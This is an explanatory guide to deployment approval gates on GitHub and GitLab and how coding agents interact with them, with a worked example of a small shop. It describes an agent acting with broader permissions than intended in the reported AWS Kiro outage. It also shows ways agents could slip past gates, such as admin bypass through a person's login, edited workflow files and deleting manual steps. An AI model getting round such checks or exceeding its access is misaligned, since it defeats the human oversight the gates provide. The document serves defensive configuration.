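# Deployment approval gates for changes written by AI agents: GitHub environments, GitLab protected environments and Spinnaker manual judgment

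## From a code change to a live system: where a person can stop it

A deployment gate holds an automated job just before it changes a live system, until a person approves it, a timer runs out or a check passes. GitHub and GitLab, where teams store code and run the automation around it, both offer such gates, as does Spinnaker, an open-source system for releasing software to cloud servers. The gates are older than coding agents, the AI systems that edit code, run commands and open pull requests with little or no step-by-step direction. An agent can now write the change that waits at a gate, start the run that brought it there, or act through the login of a person whose approval is required.

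### How a change travels

A repository holds a project's files and their history, and a commit is one recorded set of edits to those files. Developers work on branches, parallel lines of commits, and keep the version they release on a main branch. Administrators usually make main a protected branch, with rules about who may change it and how. To move work onto main, a developer opens a pull request (a merge request in GitLab), a page that shows the edits line by line and collects comments, test results and approvals. Merging the pull request adds its commits to main. A build then turns the source code into an artifact, the file or container image that will run, and a deployment puts the artifact on the servers that customers use.

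Most teams automate everything after the commit. GitHub's tool for this is GitHub Actions. A workflow is a list of instructions in a file stored in the repository beside the code. An event, such as a new pull request or a merge, triggers the workflow, and each execution is called a run. A run consists of jobs, which start in parallel unless the file makes one wait for another. Each job executes on a runner, which is either a fresh machine supplied by GitHub or one the team operates itself. Because the workflow file is in the repository, anyone who can propose a change to the code can also propose a change to the workflow.

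Take the repository of a small online shop. Its pipeline has a test job, a build job and a deploy job, and each waits for the one before it to succeed. The test job also runs on pull requests, while build and deploy run only after a merge to main. A coding agent opens pull requests. Two people, Ruth and Owen, maintain the repository, and either of them may merge changes and approve deployments. The jobs need five credentials:

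| Credential | What it opens | Job that uses it | Where the job gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-service key | A practice version of the payment service | Test | Repository secret |
| Package-registry token | The registry that stores the shop's built images | Build | Repository secret |
| Automatic job token | The repository itself | All three | GitHub creates one for each job |
| Production database password | Customer records and orders | Deploy | Environment secret |
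| Production cloud role | The servers that run the shop | Deploy | Exchange of a signed identity token |

A secret is a credential that the platform stores and passes to a job. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a job receives a secret only if the workflow file names it. Repository secrets are available to workflows across the repository. An environment secret belongs to an environment, a named deployment target such as "production". The whole gate depends on the rule, stated in GitHub's *Managing environments for deployment*, that a job that names an environment must satisfy that environment's rules before it runs or reads the environment's secrets.

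The other two credentials, the automatic job token and the cloud role, work differently. GitHub creates the job token when each job starts, limits it to a single repository and lets it expire when the job ends. The cloud role needs no stored password. The deploy job presents an OIDC token, a short-lived signed statement of the job's identity, and the cloud provider grants temporary access in return. GitHub offers this so that teams can stop keeping long-lived cloud keys. Which of the five credentials a run can obtain before anyone approves it depends on these arrangements.

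### Three decisions on the way

Suppose Ruth asks the agent to fix a rounding error at checkout. The agent edits the code, pushes its commits to a branch and opens a pull request. A person can now intervene at three points.

**Run approval** is permission for automated workflows to start on a proposed change. It began as a precaution against strangers in April 2021, when GitHub announced that a collaborator with write access would have to approve workflows before they ran on a first-time contributor's pull request (GitHub, 2021). GitHub now applies the same precaution to its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent). GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that Copilot is treated like an outside contributor to an open-source project because workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions.

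By now the agent has finished its session and its code is in the repository. By default, GitHub's agent will also have scanned its work for security flaws, leaked credentials and dangerous dependencies. None of the shop's workflows has run, so Ruth or Owen can still stop the new code from executing on a runner with access to whatever credentials the test job names. Running the tests is risky because they are part of the proposed change, which may also edit the workflow file. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* therefore tells maintainers to read the changes before approving a run and to look hardest at the directory that holds workflow files. If a faulty or hostile test sends the test-service key to an outside server, rejecting the pull request afterward will not undo the leak.

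When a person must approve workflows before they start, the reviewer has to read the agent's code without test results, and the agent has to wait. *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible* (November 2025), by Rahul Zhade of GitHub, lists this manual start among the company's safeguards against irreversible changes. By March 2026 GitHub had given repository administrators a setting to waive it, citing the slow feedback, though approval remains the default. Pull requests from GitHub's built-in automation account, github-actions[bot], used to trigger no workflows, so people could accidentally merge them without any tests. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) reports that since June 2026 those workflows can run once a user with write access approves them.

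**Merge review** is approval of a change before it enters a protected branch. By this point the shop's test job has run with its key, but the code has not reached main, and nothing has built or released it. A reviewer can ask for a correction with very little effort and sees the actual edit, which reviewers at later stages do not always see.

Repository settings determine how binding the review is. An administrator can require a number of approving reviews and can require particular checks to pass first, although GitHub's *About protected branches* specifies that a skipped or neutral result also satisfies a required check. Administrators are exempt by default. An author can push new commits after the approval, but GitHub has an optional rule that cancels the approval if the edits change. Copilot can neither approve nor merge a pull request, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns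 the person who requested the work that their own approval will not count toward the required number. On Ruth and Owen's two-person team, Owen has to review the fix because Ruth asked for it.

**Deployment approval** is permission for a waiting job to deploy to an environment. By this point, the fix is on main, where other developers will pick it up in their next branches. The build job has used the package-registry token, and the registry holds a new image. Only the deploy job is waiting. If the production environment has required reviewers (GitHub's term for the users or teams who may give this approval), the job cannot read the environment's secrets until one of them approves, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*. Owen can therefore still keep the change away from the live servers and the customer database. After he approves, the team can only repair any damage. It can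 redeploy last week's image within minutes, but restoring rows that a faulty migration deleted is harder.

The shop's registry only stores its software, which customers don't use until it runs on the servers. A team that publishes a software library has no servers to protect, and its users install directly from the registry. Uploading the library therefore releases it, so a gate after the upload would be too late to stop the release.

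The order of the three decisions is common but not fixed. GitHub lets administrators require a successful deployment to a trial environment before a merge. People and programs can also start workflows by hand, on a schedule or through GitHub's API. If such a run doesn't involve a pull request, it skips both run approval and merge review, and an environment's rules may be the only thing that can hold it.

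### Three roles for an agent

In the checkout example the agent is the **author** of the change, the role for which GitHub has built the most mechanisms. GitHub confines Copilot cloud agent to a single branch, signs its commits and lists Copilot as their author, with the person who requested the work as co-author. Zhade explains that both names appear because, when somebody assigns an issue (a written request or bug report) to the agent, it may be unclear whether the agent is following the instructions of the person who wrote the issue or the person who assigned it. GitHub requires the person who assigns the agent to have write access, and attributes the request to that person and the resulting actions to the agent.

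An agent can also be the **initiator** of a run, the account that the platform records as having started it. The agent might start the deploy workflow directly or trigger it with a push. GitHub's automations can launch Copilot with no person present, on a schedule or in response to an event, and GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to whoever created the automation, perhaps months earlier. One automation's pull request can trigger another automation. GitHub relies on run approval to keep workflows from running unattended along such a chain. To limit loops further, it generally doesn't start new runs in response to actions that a job takes with its automatic token, except for explicit requests to dispatch a workflow.

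The third role is **user of somebody's credentials**. A developer who runs an agent on her laptop often leaves it with access to her GitHub and cloud provider logins. The agent can then do anything those logins allow, and its actions are logged under her name.

This role was central to an outage at Amazon in December 2025. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon rejects the description of the outage as an AI failure. It blames a misconfigured role, says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and denies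 that a second outage in the newspaper's report affected AWS. It disputes the newspaper's account of the access much less than its account of the cause. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it later added safeguards that included mandatory peer review for production access.

An agent using a person's login could write a fix and start its deployment, and the record would show that the person did both.

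### Why the gates presuppose people

A deployment gate is meant to stop any one person from changing the live system alone, whether by mistake or on purpose. It divides a sensitive act between people, as a bank does when it requires two signatures on a large payment. SLSA's *Source*, part of a public framework for securing the software supply chain, requires two trusted people to review every change to protected branches at its highest level, to guard against unilateral changes. The payment-card industry's security standard, as reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4*, similarly requires organizations to separate roles between production and earlier environments "to provide accountability", so that only reviewed and approved changes go live.

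A gate can compare only accounts, checking that the one that approved a run differs from the one that started it. This check is informative only if each account stands for one person who can explain a decision and answer for it. An older version of the SLSA framework explicitly called for authentication that "maps back to a specific person". GitHub's terms of service include much the same condition, since only a human may create an account and only one person may use a login. The terms do permit machine accounts for automated tasks. Several people may direct one, but the human who owns it is responsible for what it does.

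Accountability also prompts some checks that the software doesn't enforce. An author who expects a colleague's questions tends to check the change before sending it, and an approver whose name stays on the record has a reason to read it. An agent has no job or reputation at stake, so Microsoft's *Identify responsibilities, risks, anti-patterns, and traceability needs*, a training unit on agents in GitHub, leaves all responsibility for outcomes with humans, even when an agent did the work.

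That settles who is responsible for the change, but not who has understood it. When a human developer writes the checkout fix, one person already knows the code before Owen reviews it. When the agent writes it, GitHub treats Ruth as the author and doesn't count her approval, so the change still involves two people. But Ruth may have typed a single sentence and read none of the result, in which case Owen is the first person to look at the code.

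## GitHub environments: required reviewers, wait timers and branch rules

On GitHub, a deployment gate has two parts, and different people may control them. The workflow file names an environment, and anyone who can edit the file can change that line. The environment's rules are in the repository's settings, where only an administrator can set them. The shop's release workflow, cut down to its trigger and its last job, looks like this:

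```yaml
on:
  push:
    branches:
      - main

jobs:
  # The test and build jobs go here.
  deploy:
    needs: build
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: production
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - name: Migrate the database and deploy
        env:
          DB_PASSWORD: ${{ secrets.DB_PASSWORD }}
        run: ./deploy.sh
```

The opening lines start the workflow whenever new commits reach main. `needs: build` makes the deploy job wait for a successful build, and `environment: production` applies production's rules to the job. If somebody deletes the `environment` line, GitHub stops applying those rules, but it also stops passing production's secrets to the job.

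### While the job waits

Suppose Ruth merges the checkout fix after Owen's review, and the build succeeds at midday. If the production environment doesn't allow deployments from the run's branch, the deploy job fails immediately. Otherwise, according to GitHub, the job's status is "Waiting" until all of the environment's rules pass.

Owen finds a review request on the run's page, and he can also get a message in Slack or Microsoft Teams if the shop has connected either to GitHub. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the job proceeds once he approves it and any other rules have passed. If he rejects it, the workflow fails. If nobody does either within 30 days, the job fails automatically.

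An agent that produces changes all day can leave several deploy jobs waiting at once, and the environment's rules don't stop two approved jobs from deploying at the same time. GitHub's separate concurrency setting can prevent this. Jobs that share a concurrency group run one at a time, with at most one more pending, and a newer job cancels the pending one. GitHub doesn't connect the group to the environment, even if they have the same name, so a second workflow that deploys to production without naming the group can run alongside the first.

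### Required reviewers

An administrator can list up to six users or teams as required reviewers. Reviewers need only read access to the repository, and only one of them has to approve a deployment. A support manager without write access can therefore approve production deployments, which is useful if the organization wants approvers who don't also write the software.

A team counts as one entry toward the limit of six, so six teams of 20 people make 120 possible approvers, any one of whom can release the job. Anyone who later joins a listed team also becomes an approver without any change to the environment's settings.

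GitHub's reviewer rule also can't require two approvals, because the job proceeds after the first. *GitHub Environments*, from the documentation for Atmos Pro, a commercial tool that manages cloud infrastructure, suggests a separate environment for database changes with the reviewers "DBA team (2 of 3)". If that means two approvals from a team of three, GitHub's rule won't enforce it. A team that wants two approvals could run two jobs in sequence, each naming an environment with a different list of reviewers, or use a custom rule that counts approvals.

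Until October 2023, a required reviewer could start a run and then approve its deployment. GitHub's *Actions* announcement that month introduced an option to prevent self-review, which administrators still have to select. With the option on, Ruth cannot approve the checkout fix because her merge started the run, so Owen must approve it. GitHub says this guarantees that more than one person reviews every deployment, which slightly overstates the protection because the setting compares accounts rather than people. How GitHub identifies the initiator is also harder to follow when an agent starts the run.

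This option can be inconvenient on a team of two. If Owen is on holiday, Ruth's deployment waits until he returns, unless an administrator overrides the rules. A third reviewer from outside the development team would solve the problem and would need only read access.

### Wait timers

A wait timer delays a job by a fixed number of minutes, from 1 to 43,200, which is 30 days. GitHub counts from the moment the job is first triggered and doesn't bill for the delay. The timer runs alongside the review rather than after it. If GitHub triggers the job at time *t*, the timer is set to *w* minutes and a reviewer approves at time *a*, the earliest start is

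max(*t* + *w*, *a*).

Without required reviewers, *a* no longer applies and the job starts at *t* + *w*. Nobody has to open the run's page or read the change. Someone who notices a problem before the timer ends can cancel the run. Otherwise, the job starts and receives production's secrets.

A 60-minute timer that starts at midday runs while Ruth and Owen are both at work, but one that starts at 3 a.m. runs while they are asleep. A run can easily begin at that hour because GitHub lets developers set a pull request to merge automatically once it meets all its requirements. Owen might approve one in the evening, and it might merge in the middle of the night when a slow test finishes.

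| Job triggered | Rules on production | What people do | Job starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Timer only | Owen looks at 12:20 and sees no problem | 13:00 |
| 03:00 | Timer only | Nobody looks | 04:00 |
| 12:00 | Timer and reviewer | Owen approves at 12:05 | 13:00 |
| 03:00 | Timer and reviewer | Owen approves at 08:30 | 08:30 |

If Owen quickly approves the midday run, he still has 55 minutes to cancel it before the timer ends. For the run triggered at 3 a.m., the one-hour timer has ended long before he arrives, so the job starts as soon as he approves it and he has no time to reconsider.

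Lengthening the timer is of limited help because it delays every deployment. The shop would need 360 minutes to hold the 3 a.m. job until 9 a.m., and a midday deployment would then wait until 6 p.m. Covering a weekend, from Friday at 6 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m., would take 3,780 minutes. Teams that want to deploy only in working hours can instead start the deploy workflow on a schedule. Since March 2026, GitHub has let them set the schedule in a local time zone, so they no longer have to convert to UTC.

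A wait timer can help even if nobody reads the change. If the shop deploys to a trial environment first, an hour's delay before production gives errors time to appear in the trial, though someone or something still has to stop the production job if they do. Atmos Pro recommends a reviewing team and a five-minute timer for production, which is long enough to cancel a mistaken approval but not to do much else.

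### Branch and tag rules

Required reviewers and wait timers pause a job that might later proceed. With a branch rule, a job from a branch outside the rule fails and the run stops, as GitHub (2021) specified when it introduced branch rules in February of that year.

The branch rule matters because a run normally follows the workflow file in the commit that triggered it, including any edits an agent made on its own branch, perhaps while trying to fix a failing build. If the edited file runs the deploy job on every branch, the job will try to deploy unmerged code to production. A rule that allows only main makes that job fail. Without the rule, the job waits for Owen's approval, and he has to notice which branch it came from. If the environment has only a wait timer, the job deploys when the timer runs out.

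Administrators have three options for controlling which branches and tags can deploy to an environment. These include "No restriction", which allows deployments from any branch or tag, and "Selected branches and tags", which limits deployments to those whose names match a pattern. Administrators enter branch and tag patterns separately. An asterisk in a pattern doesn't match a slash, so `releases/*` matches `releases/october` but not `releases/october/hotfix`.

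The "Protected branches only" option allows deployments from branches that have a branch protection rule, but if the repository has no such rule, every branch can deploy. If an administrator creates the environment before protecting main, the option restricts nothing until a rule is added. The same would happen if someone deleted the repository's only protection rule. GitHub also offers rulesets as an alternative, but its description of the environment option mentions only branch protection rules, so protecting main through a ruleset may not count.

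Selecting branches by name and entering `main` is safer. GitHub's settings page, as Atmos Pro reproduces it, then shows "1 branch and 0 tags allowed", which makes a mistake easy to spot.

### The change of 8 December 2025

GitHub matches these patterns against a reference, the full name of whatever the run is working on. After a merge, the reference is main. In a pull request, the contributor chooses the name of the head branch, which contains the proposed edits, but the run usually works on a temporary merge of those edits into the target branch. For pull request 42, GitHub calls this merge `refs/pull/42/merge`.

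Before December 2025, GitHub applied an environment's branch rules to a pull request's head branch, so the author of a change could satisfy them by choosing a matching branch name, whether on purpose or by following the team's naming habits. Suppose an environment admits `releases/*`, and an agent opens pull request 42 from a branch called `releases/checkout-fix`. A job in that pull request's workflow could name the environment and pass the branch rule, although nobody had reviewed or merged the code. If the environment had no required reviewers, the job could then read the environment's secrets.

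GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* announced that from 8 December the check would use the executing reference instead. In the example, GitHub now compares `refs/pull/42/merge` with `releases/*`, finds no match and fails the job. The same applies to workflows that start when someone reviews a pull request or comments on a line of its code.

The update also changed `pull_request_target`, a trigger that gives a workflow access to secrets even when the pull request comes from a fork (an outsider's copy of the repository). GitHub used to take the workflow file from the branch the pull request targeted, so an old branch could supply a faulty workflow that the team had already fixed on main. GitHub now always takes the file from the default branch, which is main for the shop, and checks the environment's branch rule against that branch too.

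As a result, a rule that admits only main will also admit a `pull_request_target` job. The job uses a workflow file that the team has accepted, but this offers no protection if the file fetches and runs the pull request's code. GitHub advises teams to use the ordinary `pull_request` trigger for anything that doesn't need secrets or elevated permissions. Where agents open pull requests, it would be sensible to go further and keep production out of `pull_request_target` workflows altogether.

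The new check broke some legitimate workflows, such as those that deploy a preview of each pull request. To fix them, GitHub suggests adding the pattern `refs/pull/*/merge` to the environment. That pattern allows every pull request run in the repository, including those for an agent's unreviewed work, so it belongs on a preview environment with its own credentials. On production, it would again allow the runs that the December change blocked. GitHub mentions turning off branch rules as a last resort and warns that doing so may expose secrets.

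### Custom rules

A team can also require a program's approval before a deployment proceeds, using custom deployment protection rules. GitHub released these as a public beta in April 2023 (GitHub, 2023). More than three years later, GitHub still labels them a public preview in its documentation and says they may change.

A custom rule runs through a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity and permissions. When a job reaches the environment, GitHub sends the app a message about the deployment. The app can look up more information before it replies with "approved" or "rejected". According to GitHub's *Creating custom deployment protection rules*, the app has read access to workflow runs and write access to deployments, and can post up to ten progress reports while the job waits. If the app doesn't reply within 30 days, the job fails.

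Datadog and Honeycomb, which monitor running software, offer rules that hold a deployment when their measurements look wrong. ServiceNow offers a rule tied to its change-management system. A team can also write its own, for example to block a deployment until a security scan has finished. After an app is installed, an administrator still has to enable its rule for each environment, and one environment can have at most six rules enabled at a time.

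Atmos Pro's custom rule adds a check on the commit being deployed. Its customers' workflows start from main but receive that commit as an input, so GitHub's branch check passes whatever commit the input names. Atmos Pro records the commit when it starts a run. Its rule rejects any run without such a record, including one that a person starts manually from main, and checks that the commit belongs to a branch the environment allows. The company acknowledges that the rule "cannot prove what arbitrary workflow code executes", which is true of any rule of this kind, so it depends on people having reviewed the workflow file.

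If production has both a custom rule and required reviewers, GitHub waits for both, so an app's approval doesn't replace a human reviewer's. If production has only the custom rule, the gate is fully automatic, and its value depends on what the app checks and who can change the app.

In March 2026, GitHub added an option, `deployment: false`, that lets a job use an environment's secrets without creating a deployment record. Reviewers and timers still apply, but the job fails if the environment has a custom rule, because the app behind the rule needs the record. The option suits test jobs that only need a key. In production, however, a job could use the credentials without appearing in the environment's deployment history, and investigators would have to find it in the workflow logs.

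### Administrator bypass

In March 2023 GitHub began letting administrators override all the protection rules on an environment, a feature it called "break glass". The administrator opens the waiting run, chooses to start all waiting jobs, selects the environments, writes a comment and confirms. The jobs then proceed without the missing approvals.

By default, administrators can override these rules. The override exists for emergencies, such as an outage at night when the only other reviewer is asleep, and using it leaves a comment. But on many small teams every developer is an administrator. If Ruth is one, she can override the rule that stops her from approving her own deployment, and a coding agent using her login can do the same without involving a second person.

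An administrator can clear the option "Allow administrators to bypass configured protection rules" for each environment. This removes the bypass button, but administrators can still select the option again, remove the reviewers or delete the environment. Any program whose access token has write permission for repository administration can make the same changes through the API, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deployment environments*. Clearing the option is still worthwhile, because overriding the gate then takes a change to the settings instead of one click on a run. For the restriction to work against an agent, the team must also keep administrator logins and tokens away from it.

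Listing a repository's environments and their rules through the API requires only read access. A small scheduled program without admin access could therefore compare production's rules with the ones the team agreed on and report any difference. Some teams keep the intended values in a file for Safe Settings, a tool that manages repository settings. Its documentation on Mintlify includes a sample staging environment with a reviewing team, a five-minute wait timer and self-review permitted. A team that copies the sample for production should disable self-review.

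### When there is no gate

A workflow file can name an environment and still have nothing to wait for. Often the cause is the plan that the repository's owner pays for. All current plans offer the full set of rules for public repositories, but private ones vary:

| Repository | Environments and their secrets | Branch and tag rules | Reviewers and wait timers | Custom rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
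| Public, any current plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private, Free | No | No | No | No |
| Private, Pro or Team | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Private, Enterprise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Private repositories on the Pro and Team plans need the most care because they can store a production password as an environment secret but can't require anyone to approve the job that uses it. Any run from an admitted branch gets the password without approval. If the shop's repository were private and on the Team plan, the shop would have to restrict production deployments to main and rely on merge review as the last human decision. Atmos Pro suggests adding a validation job, without deployment credentials, that confirms the requested commit is part of main before the deploy job starts. This catches commits that aren't on main, but it doesn't add a human approval step.

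Changing a repository's visibility can also remove a gate. If a public repository on the Free plan becomes private, GitHub ignores all its existing rules and environment secrets until the owner makes it public again. The shop would probably notice, because the deploy job would no longer receive the database password. The loss would be easier to miss on the Team plan, where private repositories can still use environment secrets but cannot have required reviewers.

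A misspelled environment name has a similar effect. If a workflow refers to an environment that doesn't exist, GitHub creates it with no secrets and no rules, except for a branch rule in some automatic website builds. If an agent tidying the workflow file changes `production` to `prod`, the next deploy job starts immediately in a new, unprotected environment. Names aren't case-sensitive, so `Production` would still reach the right one.

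The harm the mistaken job can do depends on where the shop keeps its credentials. The new environment doesn't contain the database password, but if the password were a repository secret, the job would have access to it and run without approval. The same applies after an administrator deletes an environment. GitHub fails the waiting jobs and deletes the environment's secrets and rules, but the next workflow to use the name will create an empty replacement.

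Reviewers should therefore treat any edit to an `environment` line as a change to the gate. They can also check the repository's list of environments for unfamiliar names, which may be the first sign of a typo.

### Settings for a repository where agents work

The environment's rules take effect only after a run has begun. In June 2026, GitHub began a public preview of controls that apply earlier, letting administrators list which accounts can start workflows and which events can trigger them (GitHub, 2026). TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* notes that anyone with write access can trigger workflows by default, and that administrators can test a policy in an evaluation mode before enforcing it. If an agent only needs to propose code, an allow list could prevent it from manually triggering the release workflow.

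For the shop, the most important choices are to require a human reviewer, allow deployments only from main, and prevent administrators from bypassing these rules. The values below assume a public repository or an Enterprise plan.

| Setting | Default | Recommended for production |
|---|---|---|
| Required reviewers | None | At least three named people or a small team, so that one absence doesn't block releases |
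| Prevent self-review | Off | On |
| Wait timer | None | Optional, and only together with required reviewers |
| Branches and tags | No restriction | Selected branches: `main`, with no tags |
| Pull request pattern `refs/pull/*/merge` | Absent | Keep it absent, and use a separate preview environment |
| Custom rules | None | Optional, for checks that a program can make reliably |
| Administrator bypass | Allowed | Not allowed, with no administrator credentials for agents |
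| Deployment record | Created | Leave it on, and question any use of `deployment: false` |
| Concurrency group | None | The same group in every workflow that deploys to production |
| Who may start workflows (preview) | Anyone with write access | An allow list, tested in evaluation mode first |

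## GitLab protected environments and deployment approvals

GitLab has separate permissions for approving a deployment and running it, so a team can give them to different people. On GitHub, a reviewer who approves a waiting job also starts it, as long as no other rule is outstanding. Both GitLab permissions are set on a protected environment, which only listed users, groups or roles may deploy to. GitLab includes protected environments and deployment approvals only in its paid tiers, Premium and Ultimate. On the Free tier, the nearest substitute is a job that waits for somebody to click a button, which gives much weaker control.

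### Who may deploy and who may approve

GitLab calls a run a pipeline and takes its instructions from `.gitlab-ci.yml`, a file in the repository, but the rules of a protected environment are in the project's settings. GitLab's *Protected environments* describes two lists in those settings. "Allowed to deploy" (`deploy_access_levels` in the API) contains those who may run a deployment job, and "Approvers" (`approval_rules`) contains those whose approval the job needs first. An entry can be a user, a group or a role. Roughly, a Reporter can read the project, a Developer can also change its code and pipeline file, and a Maintainer can also change its settings.

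A team can let people deploy without letting them change the code by putting them in a group and inviting the group to the project with the Reporter role. But an approver listed by name must have at least the Developer role, so a support manager who approves releases on GitHub with only read access would need write access on GitLab.

GitLab's documentation is inconsistent about whether approvers also need permission to deploy. *Deployment approvals* lists that permission as a prerequisite for approving. However, *Group-level protected environments API* gives an example in which an operator group deploys after quality-assurance and security groups approve, and neither approving group is on the deploy list. A team that wants approvers who cannot deploy should try this setup on a test environment first.

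### From blocked to running

Suppose the online shop has grown and keeps its code on GitLab. Ruth and Owen are now the service team, and an operations team of Ines, Tomasz and Dara runs the deployments. Ruth merges the agent's checkout fix, the build succeeds, and the pipeline reaches the job that deploys to the production environment.

GitLab marks the deployment "blocked". Owen opens the environment's page and selects the deployment's status badge, which shows him the eligible approvers, the votes so far and how many approvals are still needed. He can add a comment before he approves or rejects the deployment.

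After the last approval, somebody on the deploy list still has to run the job by hand, although GitLab's original design had it start automatically. The manual step prevents a slow test that finishes at 3 a.m. from triggering a deployment, but it also lets a fully approved job sit unnoticed. If a newer deployment starts in the meantime, the "Prevent outdated deployment jobs" setting, described in GitLab's *Deployment safety*, disables the older job's Run button so that old code cannot overwrite new. An agent that produces several changes a day could make it common for people to approve deployments that never happen.

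In GitLab's 2021 design for deployment approvals, *First-class concept for Deployment Approval (API Based)*, a single rejection would fail the job no matter how many people had approved. The current documentation confirms only that a rejection prevents the deployment.

Programs can also approve or reject deployments, using a call described in GitLab's *Deployments API*. One of its sample responses shows an approval from a bot account with the comment "Looks good to me". A team that wants human approval must therefore keep automated accounts out of its approver groups.

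### Two rules and the votes that satisfy them

The shop wants one approval from the service team, which knows the code, and two from operations, which has to repair the servers if the release fails. A Maintainer can enter this on the settings page or send it to the API. The request below follows the format in GitLab's *Protected environments API*, with group 11 as the service team and group 12 as operations:

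```json
{
  "name": "production",
  "deploy_access_levels": [
    {"group_id": 12}
  ],
  "approval_rules": [
    {"group_id": 11, "required_approvals": 1},
    {"group_id": 12, "required_approvals": 2}
  ]
}
```

Let *s* be the number of approvals from the service team, *o* the number from operations and *r* the number of rejections. Under the 2021 rule on rejections, the job becomes ready to run when

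*s* ≥ 1, *o* ≥ 2 and *r* = 0.

Ruth's merge triggered the pipeline, so by default GitLab won't accept her approval.

| Approvals | Rejections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owen | None | Blocked: operations must give two approvals |
| Owen, Ines | None | Blocked: operations must give one more |
| Ines, Tomasz, Dara | None | Blocked: the service team must give one |
| Owen, Ines, Tomasz | None | Ready for somebody in operations to run |
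| Owen, Ines | Tomasz | Failed |

The third and fourth rows have the same number of approvals, but the third lacks the service vote, and extra operations approvals cannot replace it. Only Owen can supply that vote, so his absence would stop the release. GitLab advises requiring no more approvals than there are people in the rule. With self-approval off, that limit is one too high whenever a member of the group triggers the pipeline, because that member cannot approve. If Ines had triggered this pipeline, both Tomasz and Dara would have had to approve.

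On GitHub, by contrast, Owen or any one operator could release the job alone, even if the shop listed both teams as required reviewers. GitLab's stricter arrangement takes more work. Each of the shop's deployments there needs three approvals and a manual start, so ten deployments a day would take 40 actions, compared with ten on GitHub.

Overlapping group membership could weaken the two rules. If Owen also joined operations, he would be eligible to approve under both. GitLab allows each user only one approval per deployment, and the API lets him choose which group he represents. But GitLab's *Multiple approvers for protected environments get grouped for one rule* lists "Allow user to approve for more than one group" as completed work. If that behavior is active, Owen and one other operator could supply all three approvals. Keeping the groups' memberships separate would prevent this.

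If an approval rule's only approver leaves the project, the rule stays the same, and deployments wait until a Maintainer names another approver. But if GitLab permanently deletes that person's account, it reassigns the rule so that anyone with at least the Maintainer role can approve. GitLab records this change as an audit event, which the team should look for after deleting an account.

### Approving one's own pipeline

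GitLab blocks self-approval unless a project selects "Allow pipeline triggerer to approve deployment". GitHub allows self-approval by default, which is riskier for a team that never checks the settings.

The restriction applies to the account that triggered the pipeline, whether it belongs to a person or a program. It doesn't depend on who wrote the code or who runs the approved job. If Owen wrote a change and Ruth triggered the pipeline by merging it, Owen could approve the deployment. Administrators, who manage a whole GitLab installation, can approve or reject any deployment, so an agent should never have an administrator's login.

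### The older unified rule

GitLab's first version of deployment approvals set one required number of approvals for the whole environment. An archived edition of GitLab's *Deployment approvals* calls this the unified approval setting and says that everyone allowed to deploy could also approve. If the shop had allowed both teams to deploy and required three approvals, Ines, Tomasz and Dara could have released Ruth's change without approval from anyone on the service team.

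GitLab soon added the separate rules and found that maintaining both systems confused users and led to inconsistent behavior. It removed the unified setting from its settings page in version 15.11, deprecated it in 16.1 and planned to remove it in 17.0. Teams that used it should check the rules that replaced it, because GitLab's *Deprecate and remove Unified approval setting in favor of Multiple approval rules* warns that the old data "can't be exactly mapped" to the new rules. In GitLab's migration example, an environment needed five approvals, which could come from any members of a group or one named administrator. The replacement requires four from the group and one from the administrator, who must now approve every deployment.

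The API still returns the old field, `required_approval_count`. In GitLab's sample response it is 0 for an environment with two approval rules that together require three approvals. A program that audits the production environment's protection should therefore read `approval_rules` instead, or it will report that no approvals are required.

### Manual jobs

Before 2021, GitLab teams built their gates from manual jobs, and teams on the Free tier still can. A manual job has the line `when: manual` in the pipeline file and waits until somebody runs it:

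```yaml
deploy:
  stage: deploy
  script:
    - ./deploy.sh
  environment:
    name: production
  when: manual
  rules:
    - if: $CI_COMMIT_BRANCH == $CI_DEFAULT_BRANCH
```

According to GitLab's *Control how jobs run*, anyone allowed to merge to the branch can run the manual job, so the person who merged a change can also deploy it without anyone else's approval. Whoever runs the job can also supply variables that override those in the settings or the configuration file, which may change what the job does.

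If the production environment is protected, only people on the deploy list can run its manual jobs. GitLab (2020) recommended combining a protected environment with a manual job as an approval step. The job, named "approve", came before the deployment and ran only a harmless command, and an authorized person clicked it to let the pipeline continue. It needed the line `allow_failure: false`, because a manual job defined this way is otherwise optional and the pipeline continues whether or not anyone clicks it.

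Only the last two lines of the sample confine the deployment to the main branch. GitLab's instructions for protecting an environment cover choosing people but, unlike GitHub's, include no step for choosing branches. An approver should check which branch a deployment came from, and the team can restrict production credentials to protected branches.

GitLab's counterpart to GitHub's wait timer, `when: delayed`, is also defined in the pipeline file. It starts a job after a chosen delay of up to a week, counted from the end of the previous stage. Anyone who can edit the file can shorten the delay, which is not true of GitHub's timer.

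### Why the approval rules are outside the pipeline file

The 2021 design listed three problems with using manual jobs as approvals. The first click started the job, so a team couldn't require two approvals. The system didn't record the click as an approval. Anyone with the Developer role could also edit the file that contained the manual setting. GitLab feared that project members would "accidentally" change the pipeline and bypass the approval rules, so it put the rules in the environment's settings, which only users with at least the Maintainer role can change.

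The design doesn't mention AI agents, but an agent that writes code needs much the same access as a developer and may edit the pipeline file as part of an ordinary task. Suppose Ruth asks one to find out why releases keep getting stuck. It sees that the deploy job never starts by itself and deletes `when: manual`, and the reviewer of the merge request overlooks the missing line. What happens after the merge depends on where the shop keeps its rules:

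| Edit to the pipeline file | Manual job, unprotected environment | Manual job, protected environment without approval rules | Protected environment with approval rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| `when: manual` deleted | Job starts by itself | Job starts by itself if the account that triggered the pipeline may deploy, and otherwise fails | Job stays blocked until people approve |
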